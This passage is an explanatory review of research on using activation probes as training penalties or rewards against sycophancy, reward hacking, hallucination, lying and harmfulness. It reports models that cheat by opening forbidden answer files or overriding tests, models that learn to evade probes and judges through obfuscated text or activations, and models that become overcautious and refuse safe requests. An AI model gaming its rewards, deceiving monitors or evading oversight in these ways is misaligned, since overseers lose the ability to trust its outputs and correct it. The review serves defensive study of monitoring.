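| Reward shaping | Penalises individual answers by their probe scores | Less sycophancy only with smaller gains from DPO |
| Inoculation prompting | Asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, so the model needn't learn it as a default | Less sycophancy only with smaller gains from DPO |
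| Preventative steering | Adds the sycophancy direction during training | Moderate success |
| Gradient-times-input penalty | Discourages the preference margin from depending on the direction | Sycophancy close to its earlier level, with nearly all of the gains |

Filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting did about as well as lowering the learning rate, which reduces everything the model learns. Other forms of the reliance penalty also failed, including adding noise along the direction and swapping in another example's value, so the success was specific to one form of the penalty.

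Fel and colleagues suspect that the failed methods need some visible sycophancy in individual examples, while preventative steering and the gradient-times-input penalty change the direction of the training update. They did not test this explanation directly, but it is plausible, because a tendency too weak to detect in any one pair could still add up over 125,000 pairs.

The penalty also worked on OLMo 2 13B and OLMo 3 32B, with values of λ between 0.1 and 1. The 32B result is less certain because DPO increased sycophancy less in that model than in the smaller ones, leaving less of an increase to prevent.

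To find out where the penalty had changed the 7B model, Fel and colleagues copied layers from the penalised model into the ordinary DPO model. Copying five neighbouring layers, ending at or just after the penalised layer, recovered up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and kept the average benchmark score within 0.6 points. Copying single layers from after the penalised one recovered none of the reduction. In OLMo, the main change was in what the earlier layers computed, whereas in the bird example the readout learned to ignore a fixed coordinate. However, a refitted probe could detect sycophancy perfectly, so the model still represented it.

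The direction is also hard to interpret. It steered the model strongly, but the words in the training data that activated it most looked no more related to sycophancy than those that most activated a random direction. When a language model described what activated the direction at each layer, it mostly named formatting and sentence boundaries. The penalty may therefore suppress something broader than sycophancy, or only part of it.

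The test has a similar limitation. It includes only questions the model first answered correctly, so a model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, even though a good assistant should admit real mistakes. Blank and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured only one kind of sycophancy, in answers to factual multiple-choice questions.

A developer may also avoid the problem by making the pairs differently. Blank and colleagues recommend taking the better and worse answers from models with similar sycophancy rates, for example by having a judge choose among answers from many models. Sycophancy fell slightly during DPO in Tülu-3-8B, whose developers had made all their pairs with such a judge, but it more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B. However, new answers cost money to generate, and the developer has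 to know which trait to check for.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results. *Intentional design*, its essay on guiding what models learn, describes interpretability as the technology the company was founded to develop and apply. Notes for a Latent Space podcast interview with its staff describe post-training as its "first big wedge" and list sycophancy and reward hacking as examples of what it could fix. Blank and colleagues, at Stanford and Columbia, provide independent evidence that DPO increased OLMo's sycophancy and that filtering did not help. Only Goodfire has provided evidence that the penalty prevents the increase, although it has published its code.

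### A probe inside the reward model

A developer can also change the score that training tries to raise. Many developers use a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. Because people often like answers that agree with them, the reward model may favour sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, fitted a linear probe to a reward model's activations and subtracted its score:

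R̂(t) = R(t) − λS(t).

Here t is the prompt and answer, R is the original reward, and S is the probe's sycophancy score. They fitted the probe on about 400 examples, and it classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. They chose λ so that the sycophancy term varied across answers to the same prompt about three-quarters as much as the original reward did.

In a test of the new reward, the language model OpenChat-3.5 wrote up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems, and the highest-scoring comment was kept. The test compared how often the feedback became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem with how often it did when the user claimed to dislike it. For Starling-LM, another chat model tested, these figures were 70% and 7%, a gap of 63 points. There would be no gap if the user's opinion had no effect on the feedback.

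With UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, choosing from more comments widened the gap under the original reward and narrowed it under the new one. With Starling-RM, a smaller reward model, the original reward already narrowed the gap, and the probe narrowed it further.

The test resembled the probe's training data, which included 92 comments on poems that a user liked or disliked. Those labelled as not sycophantic were neutral in tone, so the probe may have favoured bland comments, which would narrow the gap without making the feedback more honest.

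Subtracting a probe's score helped here but not in the OLMo experiment, probably because comments on a poem visibly differ in how much they flatter the user, while the two answers in an OLMo pair usually don't. Papadatos and Freedman also only chose among finished comments, so the model that wrote them didn't change. Reinforcement learning would change that model and could teach it to write answers that the probe scores incorrectly.

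## What happens when a probe's score becomes a reward?

When reinforcement learning penalises a probe's score, training can lower the score by changing the model's behaviour or the activations the probe reads. A developer can block one of these routes.

### Two ways to lower the score

Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with weights θ writes answer y to prompt x, and let q_θ(y) be the probe's score for the model's activations on that answer. The average score over all possible answers is

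J(θ) = Σ_y π_θ(y|x) q_θ(y).

The weights affect both factors, so the product rule gives two sums. Since ∇π = π∇log π, both are averages over answers the model writes:

∇J = E[q_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)] + E[∇q_θ(y)].

The first term is the policy gradient. Moving the weights against it makes high-scoring answers less likely. Moving them against the second term changes an answer's activations, and therefore its score, without changing its text.

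Suppose a model cheats on half its attempts, and a probe gives cheating attempts 0.9 and honest ones 0.1, for an average of 0.5. If training reduces cheating to one attempt in ten, the average falls to 0.18. If training instead changes the activations so that cheating also scores 0.1, the average falls to 0.1 while the model cheats as often as before. The second outcome therefore gets a lower penalty, and if the score is attached, gradients flow through it and push the activations directly towards that outcome.

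Ordinary policy-gradient training has only the first term because the reward usually comes from outside the model, for example from unit tests. Once the model has written its code, the test result doesn't depend on the weights, so ∇q is zero. A probe's score does depend on the weights, but detaching the score makes it a constant when the gradient is computed.

Detaching the score stops gradients from passing through the probe, but a model could still learn to evade the probe if the probe reads its activations during training. Each update can change the activations for the next batch, and attempts that happen to score low receive more reward. If the probe reads a frozen model instead, the score depends only on the text, though the model in training may still find text that the probe scores wrongly.

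### Four attempts at one task

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at the same task. In the simplest version, an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose three of four attempts pass a coding test, but the first passes by reading the answer file. The developer subtracts the probe's score from the task reward, with a penalty weight of 1.

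| Attempt | Task reward | Probe score | Advantage without penalty | Reward after penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cheats) | 1 | 0.9 | +0.25 | 0.1 | −0.325 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.25 | 0.9 | +0.475 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.2 | +0.25 | 0.8 | +0.375 |
| 4 (fails) | 0 | 0.1 | −0.75 | −0.1 | −0.525 |

Without the penalty, training encourages the cheating attempt as much as each of the two honest successes. With a penalty weight of λ, the cheating attempt's advantage is 0.25 − 0.575λ, so a weight below about 0.43 still encourages cheating, but less strongly. If all four attempts had cheated and scored 0.9 on the probe, the penalty would lower every reward equally and leave the advantages unchanged.

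Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, describe what such a penalty does if training runs to its optimum. For a reward r, a probe score s and a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp[(r − λs)/β],

where π₀ is the starting model. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, a cheating answer that scores 0.9 becomes about 55 times less probable relative to an equally rewarded honest answer that scores 0.1, because exp(0.8/0.2) is about 55.

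To test this idea, Bhalla and colleagues planted traits such as formality and overconfidence in Llama-3.1-8B by altering 5% of its fine-tuning and preference data. Subtracting a trait's score from the reward during preference training greatly reduced the trait. These traits were visible in individual answers, unlike the sycophancy in the OLMo experiment, where the same approach worked poorly.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

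Probe scores can also reward good behaviour. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probe scores to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own false claims. Checking a claim normally requires a web search, so they ran one large set of these checks and trained probes to predict the results.

The data came from the untrained model, which wrote four answers to each of about 21,000 questions that call for long factual replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, listed the claims in these answers and checked them online. It marked 23% of about five million claims as unsupported.

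One probe then learned to mark where each such claim begins and ends, and another learned to estimate the probability that the claim is false. Both use attention, so they can combine information from many tokens. On held-out data, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94.

When this probability reaches 0.7, the software shows the model its claim in a separate context and asks whether to keep, retract or correct it. The model also writes a short passage to add to its answer. A good retraction identifies the false claim, while a good correction also replaces it with a true one. Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions of false claims were good, but only 15% of its corrections were.

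Two more probes, trained on Gemini's grades, score the retractions and corrections. During reinforcement learning, these probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the new passage, so the model being trained can't raise its reward by changing its own activations.

The probes do not measure whether a passage is well written, so the frozen copy also grades the model's text. Illegible passages receive a reward of −0.2. Passages receive zero if they are vague, mention the exercise, or do something other than what the model chose. For the rest, the reward is the probability that the probe assigns to a successful result, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. Prasad and colleagues reduced rewards for retractions to 65% of their value, because retracting is easier than correcting, and adjusted them to encourage three corrections for every two retractions.

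### What the 58% reduction compares

Prasad and colleagues report that, after 360 training steps, the trained model running alongside the probes produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model running alone. For each flagged claim, the trained model writes 32 passages, and the software adds one of the best-scoring passages to the answer before the model continues.

The measure is the number of false claims per answer, minus those the model corrected or retracted, plus any true claims it wrongly changed. The table applies this measure to the published averages over three random seeds. "Harness" means the probes and the added passages.

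| Set-up | Unresolved false claims per answer | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 17.5 | |
| Trained model alone | 15.8 | 10% |
| Original model with harness, one passage per claim | 12.0 | 31% |
| Trained model with harness, one passage per claim | 7.6 | 57% |
| Trained model with harness, best of 32 | 7.4 | 58% |

More than half of the reduction therefore requires no training. A developer who deployed the trained model without the probes would get only the 10%. But training makes the harness much more effective, cutting the remaining false claims from 12.0 to 7.6 when the model writes one passage per claim.

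Prasad and colleagues divide the 58 points differently, attributing 10 to the trained model making fewer false claims, 35 to the effect of added passages on the rest of the answer, and 13 to the corrections and retractions themselves. The 35 points may reflect greater caution, since answers with added passages contained about 7% fewer claims. A retracted claim also counts as resolved, although the reader still sees it before the passage that withdraws it.

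The harness caught 56% of the false claims. Of these, the trained model corrected 22%, retracted 36% and handled the rest badly. It also changed almost every true claim that the probes wrongly flagged, probably because the reward gave no credit for keeping a claim. The original model had left about 38% of these true claims unchanged.

In about 3% of the trained model's answers, an early mistake spoiled everything that followed. When asked about the case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, for example, the model retracted its account by claiming not to know the case, then kept discussing it and retracting what it wrote. The trained model scored within a point of the original on most general benchmarks, but its MMLU score fell from 69.2% to 67.2%.

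Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final answers, so the same error could affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand.

### A forbidden answer file

Fel and colleagues used probe scores to stop a model from cheating at Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO. The prompt gave a range containing the target, but the exact number was in a file that the model was told not to open. The model earned a reward of 1 for solving the puzzle on the first try, 0.9 on the second and 0.84 on the fifth, and 0 for failing.

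The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could also earn the full reward by learning this pattern instead of opening the file. Honest solving in this experiment therefore includes using an accidental pattern, and many real tasks have no such easy alternative to cheating.

The researchers tried a logistic probe trained on the model's own permitted and forbidden tool calls (commands such as opening a file), and a difference of means from synthetic examples of cheating on software tasks. They took the highest score in each attempt, M, and compared it with the rest of its group of 32:

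r′ = r − λ_g (M − M̄)/σ(M),

where M̄ is the group's average and σ(M) its standard deviation. The weight λ_g starts at 0.4 and shrinks when task rewards vary less within a group than they did at first. It reaches zero if every attempt earns the same reward, so the penalty would disappear if every attempt succeeded by cheating. It has to work before cheating takes over.

Without a probe penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. Penalising a random direction made no difference. With the probe penalties, cheating almost disappeared within about ten updates and honest solving reached 96% to 98%, whether the score was attached, detached or taken from a frozen reader. The frozen reader was Qwen3.6-35B, a different and larger model with its own concept direction.

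As another baseline, the researchers removed every attempt that opened the file before calculating advantages. This worked in only one of three runs. In the four-attempt example, the cheating attempt would not influence training if it were removed, whereas the penalty gives it an advantage of −0.325, which discourages it.

The effects carried over to chess puzzles that came with a forbidden file containing the best move. None of the models had trained on these puzzles.

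| Model | Opened the file | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 26% |
| Trained on Countdown without a penalty | 99% | 1% |
| Trained with penalties from the model's own activations | At most 0.4% | 48% to 60% |
| Trained with the frozen reader | At most 0.4% | 71% |

The transfer suggests that the model learned more than just avoiding one file name. But both games offered almost the same way to cheat, and the frozen reader's advantage may come from the larger model rather than from freezing.

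In another experiment, Fel and colleagues used a harmfulness score as the whole reward. To protect other behaviour, they added only a penalty for drift from a teacher model. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a Llama-3-8B model whose refusals had been disabled. With a frozen reader, harmfulness on a set of dangerous requests fell from about 0.7 to 0.01. Training directly through a probe reduced it to 0.16 and 0.19. But the models trained with the frozen reader refused 14% to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2% to 10% for those trained through the probe. With longer training, their answers became moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still earned good scores. Freezing the reader cannot prevent this failure, because the model produces it by changing only its text.

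### Coding tasks where the penalty failed

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) had much less success with probe penalties in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems, repeating each experiment with ten random seeds. Code that ran earned a reward of 0.5, and passing the tests earned another 3. The model could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests, and in ordinary training it did so in all ten runs.

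The monitors were a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B, and an attention probe that read the model's own activations and was trained on related data from other tasks. When either flagged an attempt, the researchers subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward, and no gradient passed through the score. Most runs still ended in cheating. With the probe, the model ended up slightly worse at solving problems honestly than when it started.

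Wong and colleagues compared these monitors with artificial ones that gave correct answers except for random errors. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well or better, even though the real ones were at least as accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a regular weakness, such as a style of code that the probe always scores as honest, but not random errors.

The monitor's accuracy still matters, as a rough calculation shows. With a penalty of 3 and an accuracy of 90%, cheating earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8, while an honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. At 70% accuracy, cheating earns 1.4 and honesty earns 0.65. The two are equal at 82.5%. A model trained against a real monitor can lower the monitor's accuracy as it learns, and honesty may then no longer earn more than cheating.

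The model first found cheating code that the probe already scored wrongly. Later, its activations also shifted in ways that lowered the score, even though the score was detached from the gradient. Earlier work with deception probes had not found this shift. A probe trained on cheating from three unmonitored runs prevented cheating when the researchers repeated those runs, and was also effective with new seeds. However, developers would rarely want to complete a large training run just to collect examples and then repeat it.

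Weak or infrequent penalties did not stop cheating. Doubling the penalty's weight and making the penalty proportional to the probe's score reduced cheating, but 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Dropping flagged attempts instead of penalising them avoided the shift in activations, but the model could still cheat with code that the probe missed.

Easier problems also reduced cheating. When the model initially solved 49% of the training problems instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in cheating. This may help explain the better results on Countdown, where the honest solution was easy to learn. Those results may also be better because opening a forbidden file is a single, recognisable action, while a program can override its tests in many ways.

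### Probes compared with language-model judges

A probe can outperform a judge that uses the same model. Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 corrections or retractions per flagged claim from the untrained Gemma, then chose among them using either their probes or Gemma's own written grades. Choosing with the probes resolved 34% of the false claims, compared with 22% for the written grades. In an earlier version of the project, training Gemma on its own grades made it hallucinate more, but they did not repeat that run with the final method.

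Probes are also much cheaper to run. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes took 12.4 hours on 128 graphics processors and cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini's web searches would have cost $344,064 for the same number of scores, about 90 times as much. This comparison leaves out the cost of labelling the probes' training data, for which Gemini checked each of the five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price per search, with one paid search per request, the labelling would cost roughly $58,000. With that included, the probes would still cost less than a fifth as much as Gemini for one run, and the saving would grow if a developer reused them.

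Wong and colleagues found that better judges can be worth their cost. The four judges they compared had similar accuracy before training, but the accuracy of the more capable ones fell less during training. By the end of training, the model solved 19.4% of test problems with GLM 5.1 as judge and 12.7% with Qwen3 235B. Some cheating programs that got past a judge came with reassuring explanations. Such explanations appeared after the code in 29% of cheating attempts with the judge and 5% without it, but they correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes (−0.03). Learning to fool one judge also made the others less accurate.

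The comparison also depended on the task. Wong and colleagues trained the same small model to answer medical questions, where agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis earned half the full reward. They also trained it to write biographies, where inventing details could earn it more reward. For the improved monitors, they used lower thresholds and easier problems, along with either a stronger judge or a probe that dropped flagged answers. The table compares these with training without a monitor.

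| Task | Monitor | Change in unwanted behaviour | Effect on task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Probe | −22.4 points | −1.2 points |
| Medical questions | Judge | −23.2 points | None |
| Biographies | Probe | −9 points | Similar to the basic monitor |
| Biographies | Judge | −86.2 points | Similar to the basic monitor |

The biography probe caught 68% of false answers in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues had better results on hallucination with probes trained on more than a million false claims from the same model and the same kind of question. A probe takes little compute to run, but it may need expensive labels from the task where the developer will use it.

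### Limiting activations without training

Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, avoid the risk of training a model to evade a probe by leaving the weights alone. They studied Qwen3.5-27B on programming tasks with faulty tests that an honest solution could not pass. From a small number of labelled transcripts, they found a direction v that separated reasoning in favour of cheating from reasoning that rejected it. While the model reasons, their software changes each activation z to

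z − max(0, z·v − τ)v.

With a threshold τ of 1, the method reduces an activation's component along v from 3 to 1 but leaves a component of 0.5 unchanged. It therefore changes less of the model's reasoning than adding the same vector at every token does.

Meek and colleagues report that the method significantly reduced cheating with little loss of ability, and that it also worked outside programming. Written instructions against cheating worked well too, although the researchers expect them to become less reliable over long tasks.

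### Small models and simple tasks

The models trained with probe rewards in these experiments had between 4 and 12 billion parameters. Larger models may represent cheating more clearly, which would make probes more accurate, but they may also be better at evading the probes. Wong and colleagues tested only one small model, without letting it reason before answering, and Fel and colleagues ran each Countdown method only three times, so neither result reliably predicts how a much larger model would respond.

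The reward-hacking experiments also used loopholes that the researchers already knew and could detect exactly. Developers of a commercial coding assistant would not have a complete list of possible cheats, so they might not notice that a probe had stopped working. The Countdown results are somewhat encouraging because a direction based on synthetic software cheating worked on a different task.

The longer a task is, the more likely a probe's false alarms are to penalise an honest attempt. Meek and colleagues used transcripts of about 80,000 tokens, with up to 120 turns. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 1% of harmless tool calls, its errors are independent, and one flag is enough for a penalty. The probe would wrongly penalise about 5% of honest attempts with five tool calls, but 70% of those with 120.

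## Does a probe still work after a model has been trained against it?

Suppose a developer penalises a cheating probe's score during training, and the score falls. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may still cheat in a way the probe doesn't detect, which researchers call circumvention or obfuscation. Training may also have shifted the activations for reasons unrelated to the penalty, so that the probe's score no longer reliably indicates cheating.

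To tell these apart, researchers need a measure of behaviour that doesn't depend on the probe, such as a record of which files the model opened. They can then test whether the original probe still separates cheating from honest work, and whether a new probe trained on the finished model's activations does. They can also run the same text through the model as it was before and after training. Since the text is the same, any difference in the original probe's scores must come from a change in the activations.

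Most of the results are AUROC values, which give the chance that a detector scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect detector gives 1.0, and a value well below 0.5 means the detector ranks the examples backwards.

A probe can keep its AUROC and still fail as an alarm. Suppose harmful answers score 1.0, harmless ones score −1.0, and training moves every activation by −2 along v, the same push as in the earlier two-dimensional example. The scores fall to −1.0 and −3.0. An alarm that triggers above zero would now miss every harmful answer, but the AUROC would not change, because harmful answers still score higher than harmless ones.

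### Probes that fail without any penalty

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on Python programming tasks. The models could see the test that their function had to pass, so they could hard-code the answer by writing a function that just returned it. A penalty on length made hard-coding the most rewarding strategy. In some runs, the researchers also subtracted a deception probe's score from the reward.

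Such a run can end in four ways:

| Outcome | Does the model cheat? | Does the probe catch it in the original model's activations? | Does the probe catch it in the trained model's activations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | | |
| Open cheating | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obfuscated policy | Yes | No | No |
| Obfuscated activations | Yes | Yes | No |

A model with an obfuscated policy writes different text, usually adding a justification for the hard-coding. With obfuscated activations, the probe would still give the text a high score if it read the original model's activations, but it no longer does when it reads the trained model's.

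Stronger KL and probe penalties made honesty more likely. The KL penalty, which discourages drift from the starting model, helped because that model seldom hard-codes or writes elaborate justifications. When both penalties were strong enough, the four models in the study became honest and passed the tests as often as models with no incentive to cheat.

In the most informative runs, which had no probe penalty, the models learned to hard-code. The AUROC of general deception probes, which the researchers had fitted on other kinds of dishonesty, fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, while a new probe fitted on examples of hard-coding scored 1.00. The models also called hard-coding acceptable more often, in 45% to 65% of answers after training, up from 10% to 40% before. They had apparently come to represent hard-coding as something other than deception, although they still represented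 it clearly.

A drop in a probe's accuracy therefore does not by itself show that training against the probe caused the drop. Researchers also need a run on the same task without the penalty, because only the difference between the two runs can be attributed to the penalty. In Taufeeque and colleagues' experiments, the probe penalty did not make the shift in activations any larger. That may not always hold, since Wong and colleagues saw activations shift in ways that lowered a detached probe's score.

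Ordinary updates can also make a probe unreliable. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for harmfulness, high-stakes situations, private information and requests that call for refusal, on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan then updated the models, without using a probe in the training, and tested the unchanged probes in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and random seed. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory, reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, and the AUROC fell below 0.70 in about one fine-tuned case in seven.

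The damage depended on the concept. Probes for private information had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for the refusal probes. But refusal probes can also degrade. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on refusals and found that ordinary probes on a similar task lost 8 to 10 AUROC points.

### Lie detectors in preference training

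A developer can also use a probe to label training data instead of scoring the model while it learns. For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) built a dataset of 65,000 questions, each with background information, a truthful answer and a deceptive answer that the background directly contradicts. In one example, a company's app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

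The lie detector was a logistic probe on the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fitted on 5% of the data. A simulated labeller then compared the two answers to each remaining question. It scored a truthful answer 1, a lie the detector caught −1, and a lie it missed 2, because a person who doesn't notice a lie may prefer it. Cundy and Gleave trained the model on the resulting preferences with either DPO or GRPO. For GRPO, they first trained a reward model on the same preferences.

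If the detector catches a share p of lies, a lie is worth 2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p on average, which is less than the 1 for an honest answer when p is above one-third. A model that could not tell which lies the detector would miss should therefore become honest even if the detector is fairly weak.

Models trained with GRPO gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time when the detector caught less than about 70% of lies. GRPO has the model write many answers and rewards the best ones, so training could find the kinds of lie the detector missed. DPO only uses answers that already exist, and models trained with it lied less than 25% of the time for realistic detectors. They seem to have learned roughly how often the labels favoured lies, but not which lies escaped detection.

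With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a weak KL penalty led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers, while a strong one brought lying close to zero. The strength of the penalty made much less difference with a detector that caught about 90% of lies.

Even for the deceptive models, the detector could still partly distinguish lies from truthful answers. In one GRPO run, the detector caught 57% of lies in the original data, and 93% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. Almost all of these deceptive answers scored below the alarm threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but caused more false alarms.

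Cundy and Gleave always applied the detector to the original model's activations. Their results therefore show how training changed the text, but not whether a probe could still detect lies in the trained model's own activations.

### Fine-tuning against toxicity probes

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested the trained model's activations. They used Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, and had it reply to toxic internet comments. For DPO, the model wrote five replies to each comment, and a probe chose the least toxic as the preferred reply and the most toxic as the rejected one. For comparison, a separate classifier chose the replies from the text alone.

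They also tried supervised fine-tuning on the toxic comments themselves, as a developer might when training on unfiltered social media. Here they added the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the loss, so gradients flowed through the probe. The table gives the share of toxic replies after training and the AUROC of three sets of probes: those used in training, those fitted before training but not used in it, and those refitted afterwards.

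| Training | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-back probes | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with text classifier | 11% | | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO with one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO with ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no probe loss | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning with ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

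DPO reduced toxicity from 23%, and the probes remained accurate when a probe chose the answers. They became least accurate when the text classifier chose them, even though that classifier does not use activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training the model to prefer answers by their probe scores helps preserve the features that the probe uses. The probe loss had no such advantage in supervised fine-tuning. It slightly lowered the accuracy of the probes used in training, while refitted probes were as accurate as they were after ordinary fine-tuning.

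These differences are uncertain because the researchers ran each method only once and measured toxicity on 100 comments. The gap between 11% and 15% is four replies. The classifier-trained model also produced so few toxic replies that its low AUROC may be partly due to a shortage of clear positive examples.

### Frozen probes and updated probes

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, trained models with an attached probe as the only signal about harmfulness. Their Mistral and Llama models were the ones that Fel and colleagues later used in the harmfulness experiment. The loss for each token was

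max(0, 1 + score),

which reaches zero once the score is −1 or lower. They added a KL penalty to protect the model's other abilities.

When the probe stayed fixed, the loss fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. A language-model judge rated their harmfulness above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations moved much as in the two-dimensional example above. Those for harmful and harmless answers shifted together until the harmful ones crossed the probe's threshold, and the two groups remained easy to separate.

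Libon and colleagues then updated the probe after every training step, using the current model's activations. The probe's direction rotated by up to 90 degrees during training, and this time harmfulness fell substantially. The same method, applied to lying, raised Qwen3-14B's score on the MASK honesty test from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

After training, refitted linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, about the same as before training, and dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99. But refitted probes did equally well on the models that had been trained against a fixed probe and still gave harmful answers. A refitted probe that performs well shows that a developer can still monitor the concept, but it isn't evidence that the behaviour has improved.

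The less harmful models seldom refused openly. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a chicken recipe for a "bomb dish", and other answers became garbled. In one such recipe, a refitted probe scored the word "bomb" highest, so it could detect the harmful concept in the activations even though the text was harmless.

### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a concept remains monitorable depends on how much of the monitor the developer may change. Fel and colleagues distinguish five levels:

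| Level | Monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged |
| 2 | A refitted linear probe at the same layer |
| 3 | A refitted nonlinear probe at the same layer |
| 4 | A probe at a different layer |
| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output |

Level 5 can show what the trained model did, but not whether its activations still contain the concept.

The levels help distinguish three changes that can make the original probe fail. The model can encode the concept along a new direction, stop encoding it at that layer, or encode it there only nonlinearly.

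**A new direction.** Fel and colleagues explain this change with a small linear network. An encoder computes z = Wx, a fixed projection P deletes the direction that held the unwanted concept, and a readout gives the answer w·Pz. Let c be the input feature for the concept, W_c the column of W that encodes it, and δ the derivative of the loss with respect to the answer. Gradient descent then moves the column in the direction

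−E[δc] Pw.

The part of W_c along the deleted direction gets no gradient, so it doesn't change. But if the concept helps predict the right answer, δ and c are correlated as soon as the projection removes the concept, and a new encoding starts to grow along Pw. This is the direction the readout already uses for the features it is supposed to rely on. In the bird experiments, the background direction moved away when the penalty acted on a fixed direction, so the researchers kept recalculating it.

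If training shifts a model's representation of a concept away from the original probe's direction, a refitted linear probe can still detect the concept. After OLMo was trained with the reliance penalty, the original direction's AUROC for sycophancy fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a refitted probe had a perfect AUROC.

Training can satisfy the gradient-times-input penalty by shrinking the concept in the activations instead of making the model ignore it. When Fel and colleagues applied this penalty to the last layer of the image model, the average activations for land and water backgrounds merged within each class of bird. Even a refitted nonlinear probe could no longer identify the background well.

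**A nonlinear form.** The image model encoded the background nonlinearly when the researchers applied LEACE, an erasure method that gives both classes the same average activation, to a middle layer during training. At that layer, the AUROC for the background was 0.44 with the original direction, 0.59 with a refitted linear probe, and above 0.98 with a nonlinear probe. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again.

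For example, suppose that z₁ and z₂ are each 1 or −1, equally often, with the same sign when the background is water and opposite signs when it is land. Each coordinate averages zero for both backgrounds, so a linear probe learns nothing, but the product z₁z₂ is always 1 for water and −1 for land. Later layers can compute something close to this product and encode the background along a direction again.

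Frequent refitting may itself encourage a form that a nonlinear probe can read but a linear probe can't. Fel and colleagues trained a small artificial network, repeatedly finding a concept's direction and deleting it. When they did this every 20 or more training steps, the concept came back in a form that a linear probe could read. When they did it every ten or fewer steps, a linear probe could predict almost none of the concept's variation, while a nonlinear probe could predict 99%. The network was still using the concept, since its accuracy was 80% and the best possible without the concept was 65%.

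Libon and colleagues also updated their probe after every step, but linear probes still worked afterwards. Their method penalised the probe's scores instead of completely deleting the direction, and they trained for only 30 to 50 steps. The hidden nonlinear form has so far appeared in the image model and the artificial network. In Fel and colleagues' language-model experiments on harmfulness, nonlinear probes outperformed refitted linear probes by only 0.02 to 0.04.

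### Attached and detached scores

Fel and colleagues' experiments on cheating at Countdown and on harmfulness give the clearest comparisons, because they kept the task the same while changing how training used the probe's score. The Countdown figures are balanced accuracy (the average of a probe's accuracy on forbidden actions and its accuracy on permitted ones), and the harmfulness figures are AUROC.

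| Concept | Training signal | Original probe before | Original probe after | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Attached score | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Cheating | Other versions | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness | Attached score | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmfulness | Detached score as reward | 0.87 | 0.84–0.86 | |

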